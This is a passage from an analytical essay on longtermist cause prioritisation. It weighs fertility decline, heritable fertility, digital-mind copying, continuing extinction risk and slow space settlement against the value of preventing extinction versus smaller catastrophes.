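The long-run fertility rate makes little difference to the total, partly because every scenario follows the same UN path to 2100, which already includes about ten billion births. It affects the timing more, since births take 215 years longer to fall below ten million at a rate of 1.8 than at 1.66. That is very short compared with a million years, but it gives fertility much more time to change.

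Geruso and Spears only want to show how soon the population could become small. They say there is "something silly" about predicting that humanity will follow this curve to its end. The last time there were only ten million births a year was around 800 BCE, but the same number of births would produce a much larger population if people lived to 100. At 1.2 births per woman, births fall below ten million a year in 2280, and there are still a billion people in 2340.

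Fertility might also rise again. Spears and colleagues calculate that if it first settles at 1.66 children per woman and then climbs back to replacement, the population stops shrinking but doesn't regain what it has lost. Each year of delay in starting the climb makes the eventual population about 0.7% smaller, and a 30-year delay makes it 19% smaller.

If resources never limit population, starting the climb one year sooner would therefore add as many future lives as raising humanity's chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Starting it sooner would be a serious alternative to reducing extinction risk if anyone knew how to do it. Geruso and Spears find no policy that has brought a low-fertility country back to a stable population. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Singapore had a record low of 0.87 births per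 woman in 2025. Its government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026.

### How far ahead demographers can see

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. It projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

More recent estimates are lower. In *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think that global fertility is probably already below replacement. They find that births have fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Their statistical model covers 236 countries since 1950 and separates a worldwide trend from country-specific trends. Of the country trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. They say that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back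 to 2.1 births per woman.

Aris expects world population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, three decades before the UN does. Aris puts worldwide replacement fertility at about 2.20 births per woman, higher than in rich countries because more children die. The disagreement about whether world fertility has fallen below replacement is therefore over roughly a tenth of a birth per woman.

Countries with very low fertility show little sign of returning to replacement level soon. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 130 countries and territories, of which 44 had fewer than 1.5 births per woman in 2023. Its model predicts that fertility in those 44 will rise modestly on average by 2038 but stay below 1.5 in all of them. The UN projects that nine of them will rise above 1.5.

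The longer record also counts against a quick rebound. Geruso and Spears look at the average number of children that women born since 1950 have over their whole lives. This number has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good data, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. However, only women past childbearing age can be counted, so the record covers little more than one generation. It is good evidence about the next few decades but much weaker evidence about the next thousand years.

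*Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková 2023) extends the UN's statistical method to estimate probabilities through 2300, with demographers reviewing the results. Spears and colleagues report its finding as a 90% chance that world fertility is below replacement in 2250 and in 2300. Geruso and Spears describe it as a 90% chance that fertility stays below replacement until 2300. The second claim is stronger, because it rules out fertility rising above replacement and falling back before 2300.

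The 90% figure also depends on judgement. According to *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, an account by the campaign group Population Connection, the statistical model first gave a 95% range of 1.66 to 2.23 births per woman in 2300. The expert panel objected that the lower end was too high, since many countries already had lower fertility, and Raftery and Ševčíková modified the projections.

Expert opinion about the population in 2300 has changed a great deal in a short time. In 2004, the UN expected the population to settle at about nine billion. Even its forecasts for this century have shifted, and over ten years it raised its probability that the population will peak by 2100 from around 30% to 80%. Geruso and Spears point out that UN population forecasts have been accurate, with the 1990 projection for 2025 off by only 3.6%. But population over such a period is much easier to predict than fertility,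 because most of the people who will be alive in 35 years, or their mothers, have already been born.

By Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning, even a 90% chance of population decline would cut the expected number of future lives by at most a factor of ten. The larger concern is that low fertility makes recovery from smaller catastrophes less likely.

### Fewer people to pay for survival

A smaller population might also find it harder to prevent its extinction. In a simple model by Geruso and Spears, an asteroid will kill everyone unless humanity pays to deflect it, and the cost is the same whatever the population size. If incomes per person are equal, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on ten million.

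A smaller population would probably have lower incomes, since fewer people have fewer new ideas and can't specialise as much. It would also be older. Spears and colleagues calculate that at 1.2 births per woman, there would eventually be about three people over 65 for every two of working age. In 2019, Japan had the highest ratio of any country, at one for every two.

This would raise the long-term value ratio of smaller catastrophes. Suppose a war kills half the population, numbers never recover, and the smaller population adds a 10% chance of extinction soon afterwards. Humanity keeps 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of its expected future lives. It loses 55%, so the ratio is 1.1 instead of 1.

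But low fertility alone would take centuries to shrink the population to ten million. At 1.2 births per woman, the population is a billion in 2340 and halves about every 40 years, so it reaches ten million around 2600. At higher fertility rates it takes longer. The model also covers only threats that are equally likely whatever the size of the population. Some dangers might shrink with the population, for example if fewer people were able to build weapons. The asteroid example therefore shows that a larger population can help, but not that total extinction risk rises as the population falls.

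### The case for larger families in the end

People who want many children tend to have more of them. If those children share the preference, even partly, it becomes more common in each generation, and fertility rises.

Collins and Page (2018) add this effect to the UN's method in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Twin and family studies suggest that genes explain roughly 20–40% of the variation in family size in modern societies. Among Danish women, the figure was close to zero before birth rates fell and as high as 40–50% while they were falling. Genes can influence family size more when people have more choice about it.

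Their model can be written, for one generation, as

change in fertility = h² × (θ − f).

Here h² is heritability, which they set at 0.3, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in. θ is larger than f because more children grow up in big families. If half of women have no children and half have four, the average woman has two, but every child grows up in a family with four children.

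This raises the forecast for world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21. The population in 2100 is forecast to be 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and still growing. European fertility rises to 2.46.

The rise is this fast largely because Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ always equals f + 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 births per generation, whatever level it starts from. It would get from 1.66 to replacement in about 40 years. After a thousand years women would be having more than ten children each, which is no more believable than the curve that leads to zero.

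Family sizes in low-fertility countries may also vary less than the Poisson distribution implies. Geruso and Spears illustrate a fertility rate of 1.66 with nine women: one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. For this group, θ is only 0.4 above f, so fertility rises by 0.12 births per generation and takes about a century to reach replacement.

Direct comparisons of parents and children suggest an even weaker effect. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each extra sibling is associated with about 4% higher fertility. At 1.66 births per woman, that is 0.07 extra births, compared with 0.3 in the model. With 0.07 in place of h², fertility takes about 180 years to rise to replacement with the Poisson distribution and 440 years with the nine women. All these times hold only if nothing else pushes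 fertility down.

Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase to above replacement, but fertility then fell in many of those countries. World fertility is already close to the 2.21 that Collins and Page predicted for the end of the century, though they had warned that cultural or environmental change could speed up or slow down the effect of selection on fertility. These failures count against the predicted timing, but selection could still be raising fertility slightly while other changes lower it much more.

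In *Future Fertility*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that having fewer children as people get richer is not adaptive behaviour of the sort evolution would have produced. For most of human history, a desire for sex was enough to produce children. Now that people have reliable contraception, a direct desire for children has much more effect on how many children they have, so if that desire is heritable, we should expect it to spread.

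### When children leave the group

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that a group can have many children and still shrink if too many of them leave. Their model has a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type and counts only women. Each high-fertility woman has F daughters, and each daughter stays high-fertility with probability p. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

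p × F < 1.

If women in a high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters, and each daughter has an 80% chance of staying, every 100 women have 120 daughters, of whom only 96 remain in the group.

In their main example, people switch in both directions. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters become high-fertility. Daughters tend to resemble their mothers and the larger group has above-replacement fertility, but the population still shrinks. Heritable fertility therefore does not guarantee growth.

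The example is very close to the dividing line between decline and growth, though. Solving the equations shows that the population shrinks by only 1.3% per generation, so it takes about 1,600 years to halve. If 82% of high-fertility daughters stayed instead of 80%, the population would grow.

Arenberg and colleagues also have evidence that high fertility is disappearing. In surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, women's average number of children by age 30 fell in all but two. In India, it fell in all 16 groups they compared, which were defined by region, religion, education and whether the women live in a city. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but lifetime births fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988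 to 43% in 2019.

This is strong evidence that no large group is about to reverse the decline, but much weaker evidence about small groups. A high-fertility community of a few thousand people that kept nearly all its children as members would barely affect national averages now, but it could have an enormous effect on population later.

### Selection over 100,000 years

In an online discussion of Alexandrie and Eden's working paper, a critic argued that genetic and cultural selection for high fertility should be huge over hundreds of generations. The critic therefore found it implausible that a population would stay far below carrying capacity for 100,000 years unless something actively prevented people from having children.

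Alexandrie agreed that this was important, and the paper itself says that Malthusian dynamics might return for evolutionary reasons. In reply, he cited Arenberg and colleagues' model and added that such long periods matter only if humanity has a decent chance of surviving them. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of lasting 100,000 years is 0.004%.

The critic's objection still stands, because the model has only two types of people and, in its main version, fixed chances of switching between them. Over a long enough time, selection would also favour groups that are better at keeping their children. Suppose a community of 8,000 people has 1.2 daughters per woman and keeps 90% of them. It grows by 8% per generation and reaches eight billion in about 5,400 years. These figures are invented, but only one community among thousands would need to sustain similar rates for this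 to happen.

Alexandrie's point about survival is also weaker if selection can work this quickly. With a 1% extinction risk per century, humanity has a 58% chance of surviving for 5,400 years. In most possible futures, it would then at least begin to return to resource limits.

But the critic hasn't shown that selection must raise fertility in the long run. A community that grows from thousands to billions has to spread into new places and live among other people, and its children may be tempted to leave. Arenberg and colleagues discuss a model by Kolk and colleagues in which selection eventually restores high fertility after a low-fertility way of life appears. In that model, the population can keep declining only if people keep inventing new low-fertility ways of life. That seems possible, because cultures can change within decades, while selection takes many generations to respond.

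Current evidence suggests that low fertility will probably last for at least several generations, but a return to resource limits becomes more plausible the further ahead we look. The implications for smaller catastrophes depend on how long humanity lasts. If low fertility continues for 5,000 years and resources limit the population after that, a pandemic now would have a long-term value ratio of at most about 0.5 if the future lasts 10,000 years, and about 0.005 if it lasts a million.

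### Copies instead of children

Digital minds could bring back resource limits much sooner, because making more of them doesn't depend on anyone wanting to be a parent. As long as a copy of a digital mind earns more from its work than it costs in energy and hardware to run, its owner can profit by making another. As the number of copies grows, they compete for the same energy and land, so their earnings fall until they only just cover the running cost.

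This is the Malthusian model, with the running cost in place of the wage at which people replace themselves. The parameter α measures how heavily production depends on the fixed resource. If α is 0.5, halving the running cost quadruples the number of minds.

Recovery from a catastrophe could also be very fast. If the number of copies doubled every year, a 99% loss would take seven years to make up. In practice, the limit would be how quickly the survivors could build computers and power stations. Even a war that destroyed minds and capital in equal proportion might have only a temporary effect, because the remaining minds could build more hardware and run more copies on it.

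On the total view, the copies add value only if they have wellbeing. Machines that do human work without experiencing anything would not add to the number of lives, but they could still affect human births. If machines did most of the childcare, parents would give up less paid work for each child, so higher incomes would be more likely to lead to larger families. But if machines also did most paid work, losing half of humanity might hardly raise wages, which would weaken the usual Malthusian recovery.

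Geruso and Spears doubt that anyone should be confident that such technology will arrive within 300 years, before there are too few scientists and engineers to develop it. That is a good reason not to rely on it, but in their own projections there would be plenty of people to work on it for most of that time. Even at 1.2 births per woman, the world would have a billion people in 2340, about as many as in the early 19th century.

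Digital populations might not grow to the limit either. If governments restricted copying, their rules would determine the number of minds, much as norms about family size determine human births in the social determinants model. The rules would have to cover everyone with the hardware, because a group that copied minds freely might outnumber everyone else within a few years, while a human community that ignored the prevailing norm might need thousands of years to do so.

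## How continuing risk and slow space settlement shrink the expected future

A return to resource limits adds people only if humanity is still around when it happens. Surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next one, and estimates like 10^16 or 10^24 future lives are much too high if the danger continues. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that for this and related reasons published calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. (A later version appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2024.)

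The first mistake he describes is quoting the risk over all of history, which no single generation controls, instead of the risk per century. The second is ignoring background risk, the chance of extinction from causes that an intervention doesn't touch. The third is assuming that people will fill whatever space they can. He bases this last criticism largely on the low-fertility projections, but he also applies it to the settlement of other stars.

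### Adding up the centuries

Suppose the chance of extinction is r in every century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If v people live in each century that humanity survives, the expected number of future lives is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …].

The sum stops when the Earth or the galaxy becomes uninhabitable, but by then the terms are usually so small that the total is close to v(1 − r)/r. This is 99v at a risk of 1% a century and 4v at 20%. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives is based on a billion lives per century for ten million centuries. It falls to about 10^11 with a 1% risk and to 4 × 10^9 with a 20% risk, which is fewer people than are alive today.

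| Scenario | No extinction | 0.1% a century | 1% a century | 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 10^12 | 10^11 | 4 × 10^9 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 10^13 | 10^12 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^28 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^25 |

Thorstad chose 20% because many people who want to prioritise extinction risk hold similar estimates. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks was 19% by 2100.

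The figures in the last two rows are still far too high because they spread the population evenly over time, as if people already filled the galaxy. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and with a 20% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long is around 10^-97.

Bostrom claims that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10^8 lives. He gets this figure by multiplying 10^-8 by 10^16, which assumes that if humanity survives this century, the expected number of future lives is 10^16. Humanity has even a 10^-8 chance of lasting ten million centuries only if the risk per century is about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%.

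If we lower this century's risk by an amount f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, we add v × f/r expected lives. Bostrom's reduction in risk then adds 1,000 expected lives if the background risk is 1%, and 50 if it is 20%.

Because the gain is divided by r, pessimism about extinction weakens the case for preventing it. A fixed cut in this century's risk is worth one-twentieth as much when r is 20% as when it is 1%, since the people it saves are likely to die out soon anyway. Even removing all risk for a century, so that f equals r, adds only v lives, or one century's worth of people, whatever r is. Thorstad remarks that many people in this debate may have been arguing for their opponents' side. He develops the point in an earlier paper, which Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes.

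Ord made much the same observation in his book *The Precipice*. A large risk may be easier to reduce than a small one, so pessimists shouldn't necessarily spend less. If a given budget always removes the same fraction of the risk, it achieves a larger reduction when the risk is higher, and this exactly offsets the smaller expected future.

### What happens to the price of biosecurity

Thorstad applies these formulas to a widely cited 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagine spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by a relative 1%. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, extinction costs 10^16 life-years. The price of a life-year is then

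$250 billion / (N × 10^16 × 0.01),

where N is the biological risk per century. They estimate N in three ways. With their third method it lies between 0.005% and 0.014%, and the price is between $18 and $50.

The figure of 10^16 life-years is right only if nothing else kills everyone in the meantime. If the background risk of extinction is r per century, a population of ten billion can expect to survive for about 1/r centuries, so the formula should use 10^12/r life-years. At a risk of 1% per century, that is 10^14 life-years, and each costs 100 times as much. At 20%, it is 5 × 10^12, and each costs 2,000 times as much.

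| Biological risk per century | Original price per life-year | With 1% total risk | With 20% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $0.50 | $25 to $50 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $3,000 to $150,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

(The first row differs from Thorstad's working paper in two places. His tables have $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50, and $13 where it gives $25 once biological risk can't exceed total risk.)

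Thorstad compares these prices with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Only the first row at 1% total risk is cheaper than that. But many governments pay tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year, and by that standard the third row is still very good value at 1% risk and borderline at 20%. So continuing risk doesn't make biosecurity a poor use of public money, though on most of these figures biosecurity would no longer be a philanthropist's best option.

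These prices assume that the programme works for one century. Thorstad also tries a version in which it lowers biological risk by 1% in every century. This puts the third row at $7,100 to $20,000 with 20% total risk. With 1% total risk, the result is the original $18 to $50, but only by coincidence. The gain in this version is roughly proportional to 1/r², which is 10,000 when r is 1%, and a million years also contains 10,000 centuries.

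He also mentions a problem that could matter as much, but sets it aside. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the biological risk and the length of the future separately and then multiply them, but riskier worlds have shorter futures. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world with a 1% biological risk and 100 centuries ahead of it, or in one with a 0.001% risk and 10,000 centuries. Multiplying the average risk by the average length gives an expected loss of 25.3 centuries. Calculating the expected loss in each world first and then averaging gives 0.55 centuries, about 46 times less.

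### How fast people settle the stars

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) allows for both continuing risk and expansion into space. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund global health programmes, which would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. The other is to raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by a tiny amount, p.

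He sets p at 2 × 10^-14. This supposes that devoting all human labour to survival for a thousand years would raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. After the thousand years, people start settling stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the second option is

p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt.

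Here r is the risk per year, so e^(−rt) is the chance of surviving t years of settlement. Life on Earth is worth v_e, or 6 billion QALYs a year, and each settled star adds v_s, or 300 million. The number of stars within reach is n(st), where s is the speed of expansion. This number grows with the cube of time while settlers are still inside the galaxy, because the region they are filling is a sphere.

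When settlement accounts for most of the value, the integral is proportional to s³/r⁴, so cutting the annual risk r to a tenth makes the future 10,000 times more valuable. The long-term option is better if the annual risk is below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century.

Thorstad thinks the assumed expansion is too fast. Settlers who have just reached an empty world with plentiful resources have little reason to leave. If a colony takes a thousand years to become crowded enough for people to move on, and the next star is five light-years away, the average speed is 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%. The annual risk then has to be below 0.0000145, or about 0.145% per century.

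A twentyfold fall in speed makes the settled region 8,000 times smaller at any given date, but the required risk falls only about tenfold because risk enters the equation to the fourth power. Thorstad reports that at the slower speed and the old threshold of 0.000135, global health is 500 times better. The equation gives nearly 5,000, which strengthens his argument.

His figure of a thousand years may be too long because it describes a typical colony, while the frontier moves at the pace of the settlers who leave soonest. If a few colonies in each region sent ships onwards after a century, they would reach the empty stars first, and the slower colonies would have little effect on the overall speed. On the other hand, he counts every star as a possible home, and habitable planets are probably much farther apart than stars.

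The speed of settlement also matters much less if money can lower the risk by more than Tarsney assumes. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a p of at least 10^-7 for $1 million. At that p, spending $1 million on preventing extinction would gain an expected 600 QALYs a year from life on Earth alone, and after 17 years it would have gained more than the same amount spent on global health. With Tarsney's own p and no space settlement, the annual risk would have to be below 0.000000012 for preventing extinction to do better than global health. It seems more useful to find out how much $1 million can lower the risk before debating the speed of settlement.

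Tarsney finds the case for the long-term option robust for people who simply maximise expected value. A one-in-a-million credence in fast settlement with an annual risk of one in a million would make the long-term option about 47 times better than global health, even if it achieved nothing in any other scenario. With Thorstad's slower settlement, that credence is too small and would need to be about one in 40,000. But Tarsney warns that on some plausible views about the world, the conclusion depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and he leaves open whether we should act on such probabilities.

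### If the danger passes

The analysis so far assumes that risk stays constant forever. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If risk is 20% per century for three centuries and negligible afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.0064 percentage points. High background risk then removes about a third of the benefit, instead of nearly all of it. Thorstad accepts this, and says that for anyone who thinks current risk is high, the hypothesis is the only clearly viable way to defend the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

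Ord, replying to Thorstad online, points out that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely, because a modest chance of lasting safety can account for most of the expected future lives. His example is the nautilus, a shellfish whose family has survived for some 500 million years, so extinction risks as low as one in a billion per year occur. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long would add 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the total Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

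He also suggests that Bostrom's estimate needs only a small chance of such low risk, perhaps one in a million. That isn't enough for the Earthbound estimate, because a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 lives gives an expected 10^10 lives, a tenth of what a constant 1% risk already allows. The chance has to be about 10% for the expected number to be within a factor of ten of 10^16. Ord says his own probability is much higher than one in a million, so he may well accept this.

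The nautilus's long survival is reassuring about natural dangers, although it is one of the longest survivors among a great many lineages. But most of the risk in these estimates comes from humanity's own technology, and the nautilus has never faced a comparable danger. People a century ago could not have imagined most of the dangers that worry researchers now, and more may follow. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but perhaps not from engineered pathogens or hostile AI. The best reason to expect a large fall in risk is the distance between stars. Once there are many independent settlements around different stars, it's hard to think of an accident or a war that would reach them all.

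Keeping risk low would also require cooperation between generations. Thorstad calculates that if we run a 10% risk this century and want an average of one in a million per century, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk. Ord agrees that keeping risk low is difficult and has proposed a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. Thorstad's calculation overstates the difficulty, though, because one century at 10% risk reduces the expected future by a tenth, and later generations don't have to make up for it.

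In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) puts illustrative numbers on Ord's reply. If there's a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity gets there without something else killing it first, preventing extinction now is about 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. A 0.01% credence in Bostrom's 10^52 lives gives 10^48 expected lives, and dividing that by 100 makes no practical difference. Even a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years might create enormous value if it ran large numbers of happy digital minds.

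This seems right as a reply to Thorstad's constant-risk model. The expected value of a very large future stays small only if its probability falls about as fast as its size grows, so anyone unsure whether that happens will still get a large expected value. But one reader objected that the defence needs more assumptions than the original argument did. It now requires a technology powerful enough to end all other risks, and descendants who use their resources to create huge populations. Funders who found the original argument attractive may not believe one that needs these extra assumptions.

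Bentham's Bulldog goes further and claims that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value of the future infinite. This is less helpful because, as another reader noted, every option has some chance of an infinite payoff, so all options have infinite expected value and we can't use it to rank them.

### What continuing risk does to the ranking

Thorstad's corrections reduce the value of preventing extinction, but also of anything else that protects future people. A war that leaves the population permanently 50% smaller has a long-term value ratio of 1 at any level of risk, provided the war doesn't change the risk.

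Continuing risk raises the ratio for losses from which the population recovers. When the expected future is shorter, the recovery takes up more of it, and people may die out before the recovery finishes. If the population recovers steadily over 200 years, the ratio is about 0.01 at a risk of 1% a century and about 0.2 at 20%. The table also covers the recovery speeds used earlier for the Malthusian model.

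| Recovery from the shock | 0.1% a century | 1% a century | 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 200 years | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Half-life of 107 years | 0.0015 | 0.015 | 0.26 |
| Half-life of 431 years | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Half-life of 10,000 years | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| No recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a Malthusian world where population recovers about as fast as it did in pre-modern England, preventing extinction is only about two to four times as good as preventing a recoverable disaster if extinction risk is 20% a century, but hundreds of times as good if the risk is 0.1%. The astronomical waste argument therefore needs low long-run risk both to make the future large and to make recoverable disasters unimportant by comparison.

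High risk also makes a late return to resource limits almost irrelevant. Suppose low fertility lasts for 5,000 years and the population then recovers quickly. The ratio for a pandemic today is about 0.4 if the risk is 1% a century, but almost exactly 1 if the risk is 20%, because humanity would almost never survive long enough to recover.

Losses that grow over time become slightly less important when risk is high. If a shock's proportional effect doubles over two centuries and then stays at that level, the ratio is 1.99 at 1% risk and 1.81 at 20% risk. In each case, a higher risk moves the ratio closer to 1.

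The time of perils hypothesis has the opposite effect. Suppose there's a 10% chance that risk stays at 20% for three centuries and then falls to zero for a million years, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% throughout. The ratio for the 200-year recovery then falls from 0.19 to about 0.002, because most expected lives come long after the recovery. So if Ord is right, preventing extinction is again far more valuable than preventing recoverable disasters, but its advantage over preventing disasters from which the population never recovers doesn't grow.

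A recoverable disaster could still be very harmful if it prolonged the dangerous period. Suppose a war kills half the population and delays safety by a century, and the risk of extinction over that century is still 20%. Even if the population later recovers completely, humanity loses about a fifth of its expected future, so the ratio is around 0.4. If a catastrophe that killed only 10% caused the same delay, the ratio would be about 2. It's uncertain whether a disaster would have this effect. A poorer world might develop dangerous technologies more slowly, and a near miss might frighten governments into reducing the risk.

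## Combining population models when one implies a far larger future

Nobody knows whether resources, social norms or parents' economic choices will govern population in the long run, so a funder has to average over the models. Weighting each model's long-term value ratio by its probability gives the wrong average. For example, someone who is 90% sure that losses are permanent (a ratio of 1) and 10% sure that they are almost fully recovered (a ratio near 0) might settle on 0.9 and conclude that preventing extinction is barely better than preventing smaller disasters.

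The trouble is that the ratio compares expected lives, and the models disagree enormously about how many lives there will be. If a catastrophe kills a share s of the present population, then under a model with F future lives and a ratio of R it costs s × R × F lives. To combine the models, we multiply each cost by the model's probability p, add them up, and divide by s and by the total number of expected lives:

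combined ratio = (p₁F₁R₁ + p₂F₂R₂ + …) / (p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + …).

Each model counts in proportion to its probability times the number of future lives it implies. Suppose there's a 90% chance that low fertility continues, so that only 3 × 10^10 people are still to be born, losses are permanent and the ratio is 1. There's a 10% chance that resources limit the population, so that there will be 10^16 lives and the ratio is 0.0001. The low-fertility future contributes 2.7 × 10^10 expected lives and the resource-limited one contributes 10^15. The combined ratio is about 0.00013, so preventing extinction is nearly 8,000 times as good a use of money as preventing a smaller catastrophe, even though the resource-limited model behind this result has only a 10% chance of being true.

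Alexandrie and Eden concede in a footnote that Malthusian futures could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely, because some of them contain the most value. This seems to me the most serious problem for their challenge, and it deserves a fuller discussion.

The table shows how far the result depends on the inputs. The remaining probability always goes to the low-fertility future.

| Chance of the resource-limited future | Lives in it | Ratio in it | Its share of expected lives | Combined ratio |
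|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^16 | 0.0001 | 99.997% | 0.00013 |
| 0.1% | 10^16 | 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| 1 in a million | 10^16 | 0.0001 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 10^11 | 0.01 | 27% | 0.73 |

The last row adjusts the 10^16 lives for a 1% risk of extinction in every century. Preventing extinction then comes out only slightly ahead, so size-weighting rescues the astronomical waste argument only if there is a reasonable chance that the risk will fall.

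There is also a limit to how low the combined ratio can plausibly go, because large futures don't have to be Malthusian. Norms might hold a population of trillions below what its resources could support, or governments might restrict the copying of digital minds. If there's a 1% chance that losses would persist in a future of 10^16 lives, the ratio for futures of that size can't be below 0.01, however quickly people recover in the other 99% of cases. A ratio of 0.0001 requires being at least 99.99% sure of recovery, and I doubt anyone should be that sure. With a 1% to 10% chance of permanent losses, preventing extinction is still 10 to 100 times as good as preventing smaller disasters.

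### What a late start would cost

Settling space is a good test, because galaxies that humanity doesn't reach in time can never be reached later. On the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space is accelerating, so even light sent today can reach only galaxies that are now within a certain distance. Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years in *The Edges of Our Universe*. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it.

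Each year we wait, this limit moves inwards by about one light-year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by a fraction of 3/(16.5 × 10^9), or roughly 2 × 10^-10, a year, which is about three galaxies. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds nearly the same proportional loss at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, so the disagreement about how fast Tarsney's settlers would spread barely affects that proportion.

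Suppose a war kills half of humanity and delays expansion by a century, but the future is otherwise unchanged. The loss is 2 × 10^-8 of the future, and dividing by 0.5 gives a ratio of 4 × 10^-8. Preventing extinction is then 25 million times as good a use of money. For the ratio to reach even 0.2, the war would have to delay expansion by about half a billion years.

Any added risk of extinction would matter far more than the lost galaxies. An extra 0.1% chance over that century would raise the ratio to 0.002.

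The figures also assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies we could reach, and we would lose less by starting late. If dark energy instead grew denser over time, it could tear apart galaxies and even atoms within a finite time, and a year's delay would use up a larger share of a much shorter future. Ord says that current measurements fit the standard model but do not yet exclude the alternatives.

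### Catastrophes that keep humanity on Earth

A war that stopped humanity from ever leaving Earth would be far worse than one that only delayed its departure. If nearly all expected lives are in space, a catastrophe that kills a share s of people and has a probability q of permanently preventing expansion has a ratio of about q/s. If half of humanity died and q were 1%, the ratio would be 0.02, which is 500,000 times the ratio for a century's delay. If only 10% of people died and q were 20%, the ratio would be 2, and preventing that catastrophe would be a better use of money than preventing extinction.

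The same reasoning applies to any large future, including one on Earth. In the first example above, a war that killed half of humanity and lowered the chance of the resource-limited future from 10% to 9% would reduce the expected number of lives by a tenth, giving a ratio of 0.2.

It's hard to say how large q might be. Survivors who had lost their industry, and had no easily mined fuel left, might need 100,000 years to rebuild it, but they would lose only about 0.002% of the reachable galaxies through the delay. A setback would be nearly as bad as extinction only if it lasted hundreds of millions of years or ruled out any further attempt. Continued low fertility could cause such a setback if a war left too few scientists and engineers to develop interstellar travel before the population died out. So could a world government that banned expansion and never fell. Bostrom would count either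 outcome as an existential catastrophe, so a funder who follows his broader definition already has a reason to prevent it. But none of the population models estimates q, and for a very large future q matters more than anything they estimate.

### Could faster expansion compete?

If delay permanently destroys part of the future, perhaps a funder should pay for an earlier start. Ord compares such options in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* by drawing a curve of the value humanity produces each year. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals v̄τ if the future lasts τ years and produces an average of v̄ a year. Ord then calculates how much value various small changes to the curve would add. In the table, v₀ is the value produced this year and v_τ is the value produced in the final year.

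| Change | What happens | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement, fixed end date | Everything happens d years earlier | (v_τ − v₀)d |
| Advancement, end date moves too | The end also comes d years earlier | −v₀d |
| Speed-up, fixed end date | Progress runs g times as fast | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/g)τ |
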